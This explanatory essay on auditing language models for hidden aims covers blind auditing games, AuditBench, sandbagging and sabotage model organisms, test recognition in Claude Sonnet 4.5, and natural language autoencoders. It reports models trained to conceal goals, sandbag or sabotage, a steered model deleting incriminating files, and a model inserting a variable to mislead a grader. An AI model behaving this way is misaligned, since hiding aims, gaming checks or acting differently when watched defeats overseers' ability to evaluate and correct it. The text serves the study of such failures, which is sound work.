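Cammarata and his critics can't settle what the V neuron is for, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to have a particular flaw. They then ask people who don't know the flaw to find it. They call this search a *blind auditing game* and the flawed model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

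### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an aim called reward-model sycophancy. A reward model grades a language model's answers during training, and its grades can have biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about many such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and to keep this aim secret.

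To confirm that the model had the goal, the researchers tested it on biases that were described in its training data but that it had never been trained to exploit. It exploited those too, which suggests a general goal more than a set of separate habits.

Four teams that knew nothing about the model's training had up to three days to investigate it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the planted goal. The fourth could only send queries to the model, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioural attacks, among other methods. One such attack gets the model to write the user's next message, because a model that conceals information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

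We can't tell from this result how much the SAEs contributed, because every winning team also had the training data and the losing team had neither. The data was also unusually revealing. Some documents described the biases the model exploited, so a team that found those documents had most of the answer. Outside auditors rarely see a company's training data, and if a goal arose by accident, there might be no document describing it.

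Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with AI agents as the investigators. Unlike people, who know the answer after playing once, an agent can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the planted goal in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to success. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be inflated.

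### What a blind game can settle

Blinding keeps investigators from fitting their explanation to the answer, which was a concern when Cammarata chose the images for the V neuron himself. The experimenters set the answer before the search begins, and anyone can count the successes. Google DeepMind's team recommends such games as proxy tasks. Researchers who care more about whether explanations are true should also value them, because the experimenters know the right answer.

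A game tests a whole investigation, though, so a team can win fairly even if it has mislabeled a latent. The latent can still prompt a good question, which may lead the team to find the aim by chatting with the model. The experimenters know what they trained the model to do and can measure how often it does it, but they don't know how it represents the aim internally.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

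A single model organism can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described the model as having it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

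The documents alone were enough to produce the behaviours, which weakens the check that Marks and colleagues made on their own model. A model trained on documents about AI systems exploiting a bias might exploit it by imitation, without any general aim of getting high grades.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool, comparing 13 configurations in all. These are some of the success rates:

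| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools query the model without looking inside it. One of them, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Most of the benefit came from the helper, which wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three tools scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than chat.

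The five tools that read or alter activations helped on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. On those models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent's success rate was three to four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target, though they helped with one model that opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two querying tools.

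The investigator agent caused some of the failures. One behaviour was cheating on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. Steering models towards honesty did harm, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. Sheshadri and colleagues think that how tools are packaged may matter less as agents improve. A LessWrong commenter on *AuditBench* thought that researchers had explored few of the possible methods, but still counted the results as some evidence against searching for new methods that read models' internals.

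The SAE may also have lacked a latent for whatever the planting added, because Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by training a new SAE on the part of a modified model's activations that a dictionary built from other models can't explain. In all six of its runs, latents for the planted objectives, such as advertising a fictional brand of mousse, ranked first. However, the ranking compared conversations that showed the objective with conversations that didn't, and an auditor who didn't already know the objective couldn't make that comparison.

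Allowing ten guesses also makes the benchmark's scores hard to interpret. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and be right 71 percent of the time without examining the model. The list is now public, so it may be in the training data of future agents.

A tool can also appear to reveal something internal when the model would have said the same thing if asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to separate the two. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One such rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and how risky a request is. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit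 on how much an internal tool can improve these predictions:

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the evidence in brackets. *D* is the ten decisions, *V* is the model's explanation and *W* is the tool's output. *I* measures how much *W* adds to what the investigator can already work out about the model's decision *Y* on a new input *X*. If the model has truthfully and fully explained its rule, *I* is zero, however accurate the tool is.

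The experiments agreed with the theory. When explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal tool. When explanations were absent or false, gradient methods, like those behind some saliency maps, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. These SAEs, too, were trained before the rule was added to the model, so the result is stronger evidence against ready-made dictionaries than against SAEs in principle.

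### Models with nothing to find

An investigator who says every model has a hidden aim will never miss one, but will falsely accuse harmless models. The game that Marks and colleagues ran could not measure false accusations because its only target had a hidden aim. The success rates in *AuditBench* also come from models with planted behaviours. At least two other blind games included harmless models.

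*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with other groups. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't, and gave some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

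This result is worse than guessing, but someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19 percent of the time, so it doesn't show that the methods were misleading overall. The red team had also designed its harmless models to look suspicious. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits, so the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The researchers tried SAEs only after learning the answers, and they rightly say that success then is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

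Anthropic's auditors did much better in an easier auditing game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97 percent chance of trying to sabotage the company and each harmless model a less than 50 percent chance. The agent's summary and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and Bowman caught the other two by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their goal, and some wrote about it openly in their reasoning. The audit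 also examined only what the models wrote and did, so it did not test tools that read activations.

Some tests have therefore counted false alarms, but their samples are tiny. Three false alarms out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 30 percent, and none out of two is compatible with a rate as high as about 84 percent. Neither game measured how often an investigator with an SAE accuses a harmless model. *AuditBench* could measure this with little extra work by running its agent on copies of Llama that had learned only harmless habits and allowing it to report that it had found nothing.

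Failing to find an aim is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose an auditor thinks that a model has a 20 percent chance of having a hidden aim, and that the audit would find such an aim 58 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 0.095

or about one in ten. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, the average success rate was 22 percent. At that rate, the probability would fall only from 20 to about 16 percent. Even this calculation assumes that a real aim is as easy to find as a planted one.

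### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

There is good reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models with about a billion parameters each. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often. If a tool found the quirk more easily in some models than in others, the strength of the behaviour was therefore unlikely to be the reason.

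The way the quirk was trained into the model made a large difference. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it found the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in "students" that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 percent with the most realistic method, in which the researchers edited the model's original training data so that the quirk developed along with everything else. Mixing unrelated data into the later training, which people had expected to make quirks harder to find, had no consistent effect. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

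A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways, as *AuditBench* does to some extent. Even their own most realistic models had deliberately planted quirks, and results from small models given a preference for Italian food may not carry over to a large model with a harmful aim. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model organism should keep the general abilities of the model it came from. It also checks whether earlier studies measured how natural their organisms' activations were. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often their model showed the planted behaviour. If the planting had distorted the activations, an interpretability tool might have found the distortion more easily than the aim.

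*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the program's two settings were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An automated pipeline found thousands of such oddities and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. An agent then saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour.

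SAEs, activation oracles and a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences all failed to improve the predictions. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, although SAEs had hardly helped in *AuditBench*. A weak investigator probably doesn't explain this failure, since the main results used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5, and predictors from two other companies did no better.

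This doesn't prove that the tools work only on planted behaviours, because the task changed as well. In an auditing game, the hard part is often thinking of the right hypothesis, which DeepMind's team had found SAEs to be good for. In this test, the proposed edit supplies the hypothesis, and the agent has to judge whether one thing causes another. The tools rarely help with that. For edits that did change the behaviour, the output of the sentence-writing tool explicitly included a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. A cleaner comparison would give the same agent the same prediction task on planted and natural behaviours.

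## Claims about the aims of released models, where no answer is known

Karvonen and colleagues could check a prediction by editing the prompt and running the model again. A claim about a released model's aims is much harder to check. If Anthropic concludes that one of its models has no wish to deceive anyone, researchers have no known answer to compare that conclusion with, because no experimenter deliberately trained the aim into the model or left it out. They have to argue from the model's behavior, its activations and what changes when they interfere with it. One of the best-documented cases is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released by Anthropic in September 2025.

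### A model that recognised its tests

AI companies describe how they tested a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 includes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. One of its tests used 100 honeypots, which are invented workplace scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11 percent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80 percent of its responses it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. It makes good results hard to trust, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave worse with real users. A model might also recognise a test without writing that it has.

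To look for recognition that the model had not written down, the researchers trained an SAE on its middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the misalignment tests, the ten latents whose activity had grown most included several related to fakery or fiction, such as those labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the latents could not have been reacting to suspicions the model had already written down.

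They also compared the two versions without using latents, by exaggerating the difference between their raw scores for the next word:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the old model gives a word a score of 2 and the new model gives it 3, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 4. The amplified model called the scenarios tests more often and earlier in its responses. This suggests that training pushed the model towards recognising tests, though it doesn't show that the unamplified model recognised any particular one.

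The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions that might represent such recognition. Ten were SAE latents, including "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers computed the other four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", by subtracting the activations on the second prompt from those on the first. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, it also raised the rate of misaligned actions above zero, to at most 8 or 9 percent. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files before a compliance scan, which the unsteered model had refused to do.

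Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The news site Transformer likewise reported, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, that the results don't suggest the model is secretly misaligned. Both statements are reasonable, but the experiment is much better evidence of a weakness in the tests than of the model's aims.

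### A revealed tendency or a side effect

Steering can make a model do things it would never do otherwise, so the 8 percent might come from the intervention itself. The main control steered the model along ten random SAE latents, with vectors of the same length as those for the chosen latents. In ten runs through 100 honeypots, this produced no misaligned actions, and it reduced talk of tests less than the chosen latents did. Random disturbance is therefore a poor explanation for the effect of the chosen latents.

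The researchers matched the random control latents in length to the ten chosen latents but not to the four directions from pairs of prompts, one of which produced the file deletion. They also tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, which may have favoured the directions they were interested in. A stricter control would use directions that are just as important in these scenarios but unrelated to tests. One candidate is the latent for business email, whose activity had also grown in the blackmail scenarios.

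A chosen direction might also represent something besides recognition of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because neither the prompts nor the latents' examples refer to ethics. However, the "fake or suspicious content" latent promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and many honeypots involve fraud. Steering a model away from that latent might stop it from recognizing that a situation is dishonest, whether or not it still treats the situation as a possible test.

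One audit transcript is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. With the "fake or suspicious content" latent suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that doing so violated the data policy, so it could evidently still recognise the rule. In the file deletion, however, the model gave no reasoning, and the researchers thought that steering might have put it into a mode of taking every available action, or slightly damaged its reasoning.

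Other scenarios give mixed support. On a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned tests only 10 percent of the time and never misbehaved, with or without steering. If steering had made the model less scrupulous in general, it should have misbehaved there too, unless those scenarios tempted it less. The researchers also studied natural variation by collecting ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. If recognising tests normally restrains the model, these latents capture a small part of that recognition.

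Researchers could better separate the two explanations by making the scenarios more realistic without changing the activations. If misbehaviour rose to a similar level, the rise would be hard to attribute to steering. They could also apply the same steering to a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Tim Hua, working at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that his team has trained models to act differently when tested. Researchers can use such a model to check whether steering brings out the trained behaviour or something new.

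Until someone does this for Sonnet 4.5, the 8 percent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a real office. With 100 prompts, eight misaligned actions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent, which includes Sonnet 4's 11 percent, so the result does not show that the steered model is better behaved than Sonnet 4.

### From a feature to a goal

Even if steering did reveal a real tendency, we would not know what the model was aiming for. A claim about a feature can be fairly narrow, but a claim about a goal, such as seeking users' approval as described earlier, has to explain the model's choices across very different situations, including ones nobody has tested.

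Take the deleted files. The model may have wanted to avoid being caught, it may have been taking any obvious action available, or it may have been following the lead of the emails in the scenario. All three explanations fit what it did. They predict different behaviour in three new situations, invented here as an example:

| New situation | Avoiding being caught | Taking any obvious action | Following the emails |
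|---|---|---|---|
| The files incriminate a different AI system | Keeps them | Deletes them | Deletes them |
| The emails urge everyone to keep the files | Deletes them | Deletes them | Keeps them |
| Deletion needs a plan that no email hints at | Deletes them | Keeps them | Keeps them |

Across the audit's experiments, steered models mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the researchers did not see them pursue misaligned aims of their own. This hints that one of the last two explanations is right, but a pattern across many scenarios doesn't settle why the model deleted these files.

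People also mean different things by "goal". Some would say that a model has the goal of avoiding detection if it behaves as in the first column across enough situations. Others would also want to find an internal representation of being caught, and to show that changing it alters the model's choices in all those situations. Researchers using different definitions could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the model has the goal. Claims about beliefs are ambiguous in the same way, since someone who says that Sonnet 4.5 "knows" it is being tested may mean only that something inside it tracks how artificial a prompt is.

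### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that seems to reveal such beliefs directly. It is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. An SAE turns activations into a list of latents that someone has to interpret, but an NLA turns them into a few short passages of English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector **x** and writes a description. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the vector, producing **x̂**. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

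FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) / (average of ‖**x** − **x̄**‖²)

Here **x̄** is the average activation vector. An NLA that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the verbaliser to write readable English. When the researchers started from unmodified copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained it on another Claude model's summaries of texts. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this steers the answers and introduces unknown biases.

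Anthropic's researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, it declined without mentioning a test, but the NLA produced the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more widely, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The rate on ordinary conversations was below 1 percent.

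Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed level on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

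This is decent evidence that the NLA detects something related to being tested, but weaker evidence that it detects a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that an internal state that merely tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. One description counted as awareness was "consistent with swebench task format". A model could represent that format, which it may have seen in its training data, without concluding anything about its own situation.

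The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling only 50 tokens from very long responses, but when the model wrote down its suspicions, the descriptions of tokens right next to that text did not mention them either.

Recent audits have also used NLAs to infer motives. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a reusable piece of code) after being told not to, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the NLA, the model was thinking about a grader and saw the variable as a way to mislead it. The variable looks suspicious even without the NLA, so the NLA mainly adds a motive, which is the hardest part to check.

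The researchers were more careful with Opus 4.6, which reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, when a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. A second method indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool. This supports their account of where the answer came from but doesn't directly test whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

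Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withholds full results from three families of extreme scenarios. It did so because the model had often written that the scenarios were tests, and the company expected that it also recognised them as tests when it didn't say so. This is a defensible reason to distrust the results, but readers can't judge how informative they would have been.

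### Whether the sentences are true

An NLA's descriptions can be false. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Both findings help in judging claims about the input, which a reader can check against the text. Repetition is weaker evidence for claims about a model's reasoning, because a verbaliser that tends to mention tests would do so repeatedly whether or not the model was reasoning about them.

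Šekrst and Geld argue that the scoring is at fault, because a description can identify an activation without being accurate. For example, an NLA described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular chronicle that it didn't mention. The false detail could still help the reconstructor, since it points to the right country and period. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas internally before answering. When researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". That test could have refuted the explanation, whereas a false NLA description can still produce a good reconstruction.

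Denamganaï (2026) tested the argument on one publicly released NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. In each comparison, the reconstructor picked which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It picked correctly in all 320 comparisons where the wrong description came from a different conversation. When the wrong description differed from the right one by a single false claim, it picked correctly 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which can't be clearly distinguished from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

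The second result may be somewhat too pessimistic, because Denamganaï treated the NLA's own descriptions as true. NLAs often invent details, so some of those descriptions were probably false. On the other hand, these were the easiest claims to test, because they can be checked against the text of the conversation. No comparable test exists for claims about what a model plans or intends.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes the inventions worse. Anthropic reports a roughly constant rate of false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased in NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The studies used different models and ways of judging claims, so both findings could be right. Chen also slowed the growth of unsupported details by changing the reward so that the verbaliser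 has to convey the whole range of activations compatible with its description.

Another possibility is that the verbaliser guesses the nearby text and rewrites it, without revealing anything else about the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to test for this. It applies verbalisers to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Several such models with different secret words receive the same message, so a verbaliser that names the right word for each can't have got it from the message.

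Researchers can also test a description by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hinted to Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which they take as evidence that the description captured its belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that such a vector can influence the model's choice, but it does not establish that the original description captured a belief.

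### A global workspace

In July 2026, another Anthropic team published a different way to find out what a model might be thinking about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) draws on global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. The theory holds that most of what the brain does is automatic, and only a small part becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts posture, which the brain adjusts without our noticing, with a plan to go shopping, which we can describe.

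The team's tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on what the model eventually writes, across many contexts. This picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space and argue that it works like the brain's workspace.

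One advantage of the lens over an NLA for studying aims is that it doesn't depend on a second model's account of the activations. But the lens shows what a model is ready to say, which doesn't necessarily reflect its aims. A model asked to summarise a crime novel, for example, should have "murder" ready to say. If the brain comparison holds, much of a model's processing also happens outside the workspace, and an aim that operates automatically might never appear there.

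Outside experts have commented on the work, which is different from repeating it. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses that the company invited. Two of the invited experts, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The exchange probably improved the paper, but it makes their commentary less independent than a review by strangers. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not settle whether Claude has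 experiences. The reproduction confirms that others can use the lens, but not that Claude has a workspace.

### Why outsiders can seldom repeat the work

Anthropic sells access to Claude's outputs but keeps its weights private, so a customer can send Claude a honeypot but can't read its activations, train an SAE on them or steer the model by changing them. Even tests that need only text may not work on the released model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their experiment with odd and even numbers doesn't seem to work on the public version of Opus 4.6, because the result depends on small details of how the model runs.

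Two organisations tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Anthropic published their findings. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version commented on being tested in 16.6 percent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4, but was no better than earlier models at sorting tests from real use when asked. This fits Anthropic's view that training had made the model's recognition of tests more prominent without making it much better at recognising them. Apollo Research, a non-profit organisation, found no strategic deception on tasks where other models had deceived up to 12 percent of the time, but it could not rule out that the model's awareness of the tests was part of the reason.

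These checks are valuable because people outside Anthropic made them. But both concern behaviour, and neither repeats the steering experiment. To repeat it, an outsider would need the model's activations, the SAE, the honeypots and the classifier used to determine what counts as misaligned.

Open models only partly solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several NLAs for open models, which allowed Denamganaï to test the method. Tests on open models can reveal faults in a method, but they can't establish whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested.

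### What people expect interpretability to certify

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set the most ambitious target. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for something like a brain scan that would expose tendencies such as lying or seeking power, and wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Nanda is much less hopeful, arguing in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are on course to be highly reliable for far more capable systems, and that interpretability should be one layer of defence among several.

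In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress a huge network into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend studying its broader representations instead of its smallest parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence for governments, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less dependable.

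The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports Nanda's position best. It exposed a weakness in the behavioural tests, as an extra layer of defence should, but it could not certify the model's aims. The audit is less of a problem for Hendrycks and Hiscott than it may seem, because it used directions taken from pairs of prompts, which is close to the kind of research they prefer. It does not show that Anthropic's internal methods are reliable, as Amodei's target requires, because Anthropic has not published how often they would wrongly indicate a hidden aim in a harmless released model.

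### Why agreement needs error rates

That number can matter more than the result of the audit. Suppose two readers agree that 10 percent of models like the one under audit have a certain hidden aim, and that a method detects such an aim 80 percent of the time. The method raises an alarm. The first reader thinks that it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless models, and the second thinks 40 percent. The probability that the aim is real is

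P = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of models with the aim, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. In a thousand such models, 100 have the aim and 80 of those trigger the alarm. The first reader expects 45 false alarms among the other 900, so P is 80 out of 125, or 64 percent. The second expects 360, so P is 80 out of 440, or 18 percent. One reader would probably delay the model's release, and the other might dismiss the alarm.

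Their disagreement could come from a small difference in the error rates they assume. Suppose the method reads 50 activations and raises an alarm if any one description mentions the aim, as the NLA measure of test awareness does. If each description has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning the aim, and the errors are independent, the false alarm rate for the whole audit is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the rate is about 40 percent.

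If the method's errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the first reader's estimate to 97 percent and the second's to 31 percent, widening the gap between them from 46 percentage points to 66. A third alarm would still leave them about 53 points apart. If the readers agreed on the false alarm rate, they would reach the same estimate without any further alarms.

Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate for test awareness because they have conversations that they know are not tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA flagged two of 50 internal programming sessions, and both sessions were about designing evaluations. To estimate the rate for hidden aims, researchers would need models that both readers accept as harmless. Nobody can confirm that a released model is harmless, so researchers would have to build harmless models, and both readers would also have to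 agree that false alarms are about as common on those models as on released ones.

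## Proposed common standards, and how published papers measure up

Interpretability has no agreed rules for measuring a method's false alarm rate, which makes disagreements about that rate harder to settle. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues report that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. Several groups proposed standards in 2026, but they disagree about what a standard should contain.

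### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu examined how published papers support causal claims. They want interpretability researchers to state their *identification assumptions*, as economists routinely do when they make causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an observed effect to support a particular causal explanation. For instance, patching a direction shows how a model normally works only if the patch didn't act through a dormant pathway.

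They picked ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, including those by Wang, Bricken, Makelov and their colleagues. They rated each paper on four questions:

| Question | Ratings of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what supports it? | None did both; two made an explicit causal claim without naming its basis, and eight only implied one |
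| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section on them; six discussed them in part, and four did not state them |
| Does the paper include a test that could refute the claim? | None had a full test; three had a partial one, and seven had none |
| Does the paper use a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions? | Five did, three did so in part, and two did not |

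The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

A single coder made these ratings, and some are debatable. Lin and Liu say that the GPT-2 circuit paper had no test that could refute its claim. But the paper's completeness test looked for parts of the mechanism missing from the circuit, and the circuit failed the hardest version. The researchers didn't label completeness an identification assumption, but they tested something very close to one. Lin and Liu also write that the study patched ten attention heads, although its circuit has 26.

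Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two independent coders, and again found no section on identification assumptions. The extension adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and abstracts rarely mention section headings. The result for the original ten papers is better evidence, since the coder searched their main text. But Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose those ten to make a point, so the audit can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

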